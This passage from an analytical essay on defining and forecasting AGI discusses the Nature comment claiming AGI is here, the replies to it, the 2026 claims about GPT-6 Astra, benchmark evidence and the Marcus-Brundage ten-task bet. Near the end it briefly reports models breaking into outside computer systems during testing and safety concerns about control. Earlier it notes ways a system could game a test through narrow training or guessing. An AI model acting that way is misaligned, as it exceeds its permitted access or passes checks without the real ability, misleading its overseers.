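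If nobody runs a valid test, the draft annuls the question, because a "no" would reward forecasters who had only predicted a lack of funding. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The rule about the judge's income applies the same idea to the people who settle the question.

### How a system could pass without the intended ability

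Even a carefully worded question can resolve because of a system that lacks the ability the author meant. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a market on whether this will happen to the general question, with a system that the market's author wouldn't call AGI. It stood at 76%, but so few people had bet that the figure means little. The worked question has at least two similar weaknesses.

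A developer could train a model narrowly for the test, as happened with the ARC puzzles. The criteria name the three problem types years in advance, so the model could practise on millions of similar problems even if the test itself stayed secret. It might then pass and still be unable to find the flaw in an unfamiliar argument. The author could reduce this risk by adding a fourth problem type, giving the judge a sealed description of it in advance and revealing it only on the day of the test.

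A system could also replace insight with guessing and checking. A problem with ten yes-or-no choices has only 1,024 possible answers. A fast model could write out and check every one within the hour without running any code, which a person could not. The rule allowing one final answer wouldn't prevent this, because the system would do its guessing before it answered. The author could require every problem to have at least 40 such choices, which give about a trillion possible answers. The system then couldn't try them all, but it could still make many plausible guesses and keep the one that worked. People solve problems that way too, so the author would have to decide how much guessing still counts as reasoning, and limit how much text the system may produce before it answers.

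## Judging whether the threshold has been reached

The people who announced in 2026 that machines had matched human intelligence didn't run a test like that one first. Some argued from a list of things models could already do, and others gave no criteria.

### The claim in Nature

In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues published a comment in Nature arguing that large language models already have general intelligence. They informally defined a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the mental tasks a human can. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports that they offered no decisive test because they consider any exact threshold "inevitably arbitrary".

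Chen and colleagues weighed evidence in three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for UC San Diego. The first tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues say leading models meet the first two tiers, and they don't require the third, which few people meet.

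Much of their argument is that machines should be judged by the same standards as people. We judge other people intelligent from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. People misremember things and state them confidently. A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took one, and Stephen Hawking's paralysis didn't make him less intelligent. So invented facts, slow learning and the lack of a body shouldn't disqualify a machine either.

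The same evidence can mean less for a machine than for a person. Someone who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly read a clock and follow a film, because human abilities tend to go together. Models have won gold while reading clocks correctly only half the time. A fair comparison would test the machine directly on everything we take for granted in a medallist. The second tier also came after models had won olympiad gold in 2025, so nobody could have used it to make a forecast.

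### The replies

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims about language models, argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations. They object that Chen and colleagues make their case only by weakening that meaning. But AGI had no single original meaning, because its earliest definitions already described different events.

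Their other main objection, which is stronger, is that a high benchmark score doesn't show that a system will cope when conditions change or evidence is scarce. In an experiment they describe, people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while models gave confident ratings. That difference would matter in real work, and testers can measure it by scoring confidence as well as answers.

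Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite Eloundou and colleagues' exposure study to show that models can reliably do only a small share of most jobs, but that study estimated where a model could save workers time. They also cite an estimate that AI automation will raise economy-wide productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but so small a gain may reflect slow adoption as much as limited ability. And they discount proofs by language models as recombinations of existing techniques, a view that will be harder to defend if most of the results in OpenAI's October manuscripts hold up.

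Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that people and models aren't comparable black boxes. Engineers know that a model works by predicting the next token, and he thinks this explains its behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. He would accept that AGI had arrived only if a machine's behaviour went beyond what its known mechanism could explain. Probably no machine could meet this test, since its mechanism produces everything it does. By the same rule, people would stop counting as intelligent once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain.

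Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, makes a better version of the point in the comments on Daily Nous. He argues that a large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent, so behaviour alone can't prove intelligence. With a person, we also know that a human brain produced the behaviour, and it isn't biased to consider that. Maudlin accepts that such a table might have to be larger than the visible universe, but says language models prove that a much smaller unintelligent system can give good answers. This assumes that the models aren't intelligent, which is the point in dispute.

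### The claims about Astra

The claims of September 2026 came with much less argument. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise. He now thought either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

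That is partly a prediction about opinion, so a poll can test it. In the small Cybernews poll a month later, fewer than a quarter of researchers thought AGI already existed, which suggests that Astra had not reached most researchers' threshold by then.

In September, three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", without giving a criterion. TechSpot noted that this was his second such announcement of the year. In March, Fortune reported, the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him how soon AI could start a technology company and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Huang said that we had already achieved AGI, then pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable.

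The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. According to Fortune (2026), one supporter called Huang the "most credible referee", while Marcus asked whether he had a financial incentive to declare AGI, which he clearly did. The claim could still be true, but readers would need evidence that someone else could check, and Huang didn't offer any.

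OpenAI listed benchmark results in its official launch posts and avoided the term "AGI". Information Age reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the podcast Sources. If he is right, we can learn little about Astra from his company's announcement of an AGI era.

### What testers have run on Astra

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compares the public evidence about Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. Much of the evidence doesn't come from those tests, or doesn't come from Astra.

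| Evidence | Tests |
|---|---|
| Scores for Astra itself | FrontierMath Tier 4, 97.6%; OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer), 72.6%; ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% or 99.9%; Agents' Last Exam (professional work), 59.3%; Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work), 57.9%; Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) with tools, 57.2%; AutomationBench (business workflows), 41.4% |
| Results from earlier GPT models | Turing's imitation game; the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't account for |
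| No Astra result that the society mentions | The coffee test; the Robot Student Test (earning a degree like any other student); Nilsson's Employment Test (doing the jobs people do); a standard battery of human intelligence tests |

A newer model doesn't necessarily match an earlier model's results. GPT-4.5 needed a persona to pass the Turing test, and a newer model that OpenAI trained for office work could be worse at this. People can also credit a result to the wrong model from the same company. An internal system more capable than Astra produced OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof, and Astra only formalised and checked it.

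Older tests often require a body. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. The coffee test requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Astra is software, so it can't attempt this unless someone connects it to a robot. The lack of physical testing doesn't matter for definitions limited to mental work, but it rules out any claim that Astra has reached HLMI.

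OpenAI reported most of Astra's scores itself, and some changed around the launch. According to Live Science, the ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6% in a draft for journalists and 99.9% on the published page. Two Stanford researchers blamed such changes on companies rerunning tests with small adjustments to find the highest score. But ARC Prize had measured both ARC-AGI-3 scores, at different levels of reasoning effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the higher one. OpenAI also cut Astra's published hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2.0% and then changed it back, which is harder to explain.

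### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

In his response to Huang, Marcus referred to a test he had helped write almost two years earlier. He and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, set out ten tasks as the terms of a bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (30 December 2024). Brundage bet that AI systems would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to one Brundage chooses. At those odds, someone who cared only about the money would need to be at least 91% confident to take Brundage's side, although both men have promised to donate whatever happens.

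Under the rules, developers can't use ten completely separate systems, though they may adapt a system to a task to some degree. Each task must require only modest resources, perhaps $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A panel that both Marcus and Brundage accept will decide whether each task is feasible, even if no company has attempted it. The two men left out physical tasks so that the result wouldn't depend on advances in robotics.

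The panel hasn't ruled, so the last column below is an estimate from public evidence.

| Task | Level | Where it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Watch a new film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Ordinary adult | Unproven |
| 2. Read new novels and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motive | Ordinary adult | Probably close |
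| 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality, without obvious inventions | Ordinary adult | Plausible, but reliability is in doubt |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | Partly shown, on small games |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | Plausible, but reliability is in doubt |
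| 6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | Expert | Unproven |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help | Best people | Not shown |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, with little or no human help | Best people | Not shown |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries, with little or no human help | Best people | In dispute |
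| 10. Turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | Best people | Probably close |

The evidence is best for the fourth task. Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games without instructions, usually in fewer moves than the median person who finished them. But those games are small grids that wait for the player to move, and the task covers "almost any new video game", including ones that don't wait. As for novels, Live Science reports that independent testing by the firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than its predecessor on long documents.

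Invented facts are the obstacle in the third and fifth tasks. OpenAI measured Astra's hallucination rate at 4.2% in its own tests, while Artificial Analysis, using a different measure, put it at 51%. The head of applied research at the legal software company Harvey praised Astra's drafts in OpenAI's announcement, and a lawyer there might well find them useful, but that praise isn't an independent count of how many legal cases Astra invents.

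The sixth task may be beyond most experts. If a programmer makes an average of one mistake per 10,000 lines, and the mistakes are independent, only about 37% of programs of that length will be free of bugs. "Reliably" presumably means a much higher share. Marcus and Brundage softened and clarified the tenth task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. The papers may cite only theorems and definitions that existing formal libraries already contain, or that testers can trace back to them with a little more reading. But a system still has to convert 20 papers from different fields without failing on any of them. A system that succeeds with each paper 96.6% of the time would have only an even chance of converting all 20.

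The October manuscripts are the best candidates for the ninth task, if the judges accept mathematics as science. The main difficulty with the bet, though, is that AI has to complete eight of the ten tasks. A system that completed every task except the Pulitzer-calibre books, the Oscar-calibre screenplays and the Nobel-calibre discoveries would score seven and lose. To win, it would have to complete at least one of those three, which hardly any human being ever does, and if it completed only one, it would need all seven of the others.

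Probably nobody alive could do eight of these tasks, so the test would be a poor definition of human level. Marcus and Brundage instead called eight successes "strong evidence" of generality. A machine that passes therefore has a strong claim to be AGI, but one that fails may still meet other reasonable definitions. Marcus can fairly use the test to show that Huang hasn't proved his case, but not that Huang is wrong.

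At one point, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* together gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Marcus expected no single system to manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

### Two opposite errors

Raising the threshold each time a machine reaches it, known as the *AI effect*, is one way to misjudge a claim. A forecaster who does this can never be wrong in predicting that machines will fall short. Musser writes that after programs won at chess and Go, and again after chatbots appeared, the field redrew the boundary to keep people and machines distinct. Agüera y Arcas similarly complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence.

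The opposite error is to declare that the threshold has been reached without defining it. Huang's post is the clearest example. The Next Web reports that Brockman relied on OpenAI's phrase "systems generally smarter than humans", which is not much better defined. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans this meant, at what tasks, and with what tools and memory.

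Critics can make the same mistake. Johnson doesn't believe Astra is AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. But without a definition, "no" is as hard to justify as "yes". Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he would eat his hat if Astra couldn't be made to fail at something trivial that an eight-year-old can do. Under the demanding standard he had in mind, matching all human mental abilities, one such failure would show that Astra isn't AGI. Under most other definitions it wouldn't matter much, so his prediction could come true without settling whether Astra is AGI.

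### Telling a corrected bar from a moved one

People can have good reason to change a test of machine intelligence after a machine passes it. Before IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, it was reasonable to think that a machine would need broad intelligence to play chess that well. Deep Blue could only play chess, which was new evidence that chess was a bad test. People who then stopped using chess as a test were responding to that evidence. However, anyone who had forecast that a machine would beat the world champion by 2000 was still right.

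Four questions help to distinguish a correction from an excuse:

- Did anyone raise the objection before a machine passed?
- Could someone who didn't know the result see the fault in the test?
- Could the people in the comparison group still pass the new version?
- Does the person changing the bar accept the result on the old one, and write down the new one before the next machine takes it?

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified does well on the second question, because a check that rejects correct code is faulty whoever wrote the code. ARC Prize didn't change its standard when its president, Greg Kamradt, refused to call Astra AGI. The foundation had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

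Marcus is a harder case. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, an article from the consultancy Forrester, accuses him of moving the goalposts by helping to develop a definition of AGI and then shifting the debate to his ten tasks. He did co-write the ten-domain definition with Hendrycks and colleagues. But that paper appeared in October 2025, ten months after the bet, so he can't have invented the tasks to avoid a result under that definition. Astra also had no official score under the definition in September that he could have been trying to avoid.

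Forrester has a point about holding two standards at once. Someone who has endorsed both an easier and a harder definition can always appeal to whichever one the latest machine fails to meet. Marcus could have avoided the charge by saying in advance which definition he would use to judge whether a machine had reached the threshold.

An older exchange involving Marcus shows another way to settle such disputes. Astral Codex Ten argued that new versions of GPT had quickly fixed most of the flaws on his lists. Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to get any given example right, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. They could have tested each new model on fresh examples of the same kind. If the failure rate falls as fast on the new examples as on the old ones, the problem is shrinking, but if it stays the same, developers have fixed only the old examples.

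### The verdict under each written bar

In late 2026 the answer still depended on which definition someone chose:

| Bar | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Emerging AGI", the first of DeepMind's levels for a general system | Yes, since 2023 | Chatbots at least matched an unskilled person on a wide range of mental tasks |
| The first two tiers of the Nature comment | Yes, according to its authors | "Competent practical reasoning" leaves room for dispute |
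| 100% on the ten-domain definition | Unknown | Newer models have no official score |
| Metaculus's "weakly general" criteria | Not shown | Nobody has put one system through all four tests |
| OpenAI's charter | Not shown | The best agents completed about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and nobody has sampled all paid work |
| Eight of the ten tasks | Almost certainly not | It requires a prize-calibre book, screenplay or discovery |
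| HLMI | No | It includes physical tasks and requires lower costs than people |
| Huang's announcement | Impossible to judge | He didn't state a bar |

Anyone who reports that AGI "has arrived" or "hasn't arrived" is choosing a row from a table like this one, often without saying which.

### The case against forecasting one threshold

Helen Toner concludes that people should stop using the term "AGI", which she thinks stopped being useful as early as 2022. She compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud of related ideas. When AI was far from the cloud, the differences between those ideas didn't matter, and the term usefully distinguished general systems from programs that could only filter spam or read postcodes. Now AI is inside the cloud, and one person hears "AGI" and thinks of a chatbot with tools, another of machines that could run civilisation, and a third of a conscious artificial brain.

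She would rather name the milestone that matters and explain why. Her suggestions include fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as people, AI that no longer needs people for energy or chips, and AI with moral status. The first and third are clear improvements on "AGI", but the other two seem at least as hard to settle. Forecasters who drop the term still have to define the event. Even automated AI research needs an exact level of automation, as Anthropic's two very different figures showed.

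In their 2025 essay "AGI is not a milestone", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the idea of a threshold. They argue that no level of capability will trigger sudden effects on society, because businesses and institutions take a long time to adopt new technology. On this view, even an exact date for AGI would be of little use to a planner.

The events of 2026 support them in one respect. OpenAI abandoned its planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and its chief scientist called for "extreme caution". Those responses concerned what particular models might do and whether anyone could control them, and would have made equal sense if nobody had ever used the term AGI. But slow adoption doesn't guarantee that harm will come slowly. Live Science also describes models breaking into outside computer systems during routine testing, before any customer had adopted them. Specific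 abilities can have thresholds that matter even if general intelligence has no such threshold.

A third argument is that people will never agree on what AGI means. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called ideas such as art and democracy *essentially contested concepts*, which competent people apply differently however much they know. Calling something a democracy partly describes it and partly praises it, so facts alone can't end the argument. Aguilera Briones thinks AGI partly fits this pattern, and predicts that evidence about what machines can do won't settle the dispute by itself. He adds that whoever sets the definition also decides when a company can claim to have reached AGI, which can affect its valuation and trigger regulation.

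His prediction came true in September, when people on both sides accepted Astra's scores but still disagreed about whether it was AGI. People disagree mostly about machines of intermediate ability, which is what exists now. Hardly anyone thought a machine was generally intelligent in 1985. If a machine could do everything that any person can do, few people would deny that it was generally intelligent, apart from those who also require consciousness.

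### The case for forecasting it anyway

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, accepts that the boundary of AGI is vague but defends it as a target for forecasting. He compares forecasting AGI to driving towards a region without clear borders, where the direction is obvious from far away but it becomes harder to say whether you have arrived as you get closer. A driver leaving Rome for the Alps knows to go north, even though nobody can say exactly where the Alps begin.

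This is nearly the same picture as Toner's cloud, so the two disagree mainly about what the term "AGI" is for. It was useful for discussing a distant possibility but is poorly suited to saying that AGI has arrived. Suppose the reasonable definitions of AGI would be met at different times over a ten-year period. If the middle of that period is 50 years away, the spread is only a fifth of the distance, and a forecaster can nearly ignore it. If the middle is five years away, the earliest definition has just been met and the latest is still ten years off.

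The comparison fits 2026, when experts could look at the same machine and disagree about which side of the border it was on. It fits earlier forecasts less well, because the distance was never as clear as the direction. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, HLMI was 24 years away and FAOL, another version of the same destination, was 93 years away. The 69-year gap between them was almost three times the forecast wait for HLMI.

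A forecaster who wants to keep treating the threshold as a region can use a published list of definitions to date the region's edges instead of its centre. The near edge is the date when a machine first meets one of the definitions, and the far edge is the date when machines have met them all. For the definitions in the table above, excluding Huang's, the near edge was 2023, and the far edge depends mainly on when robots can do physical work more cheaply than people.
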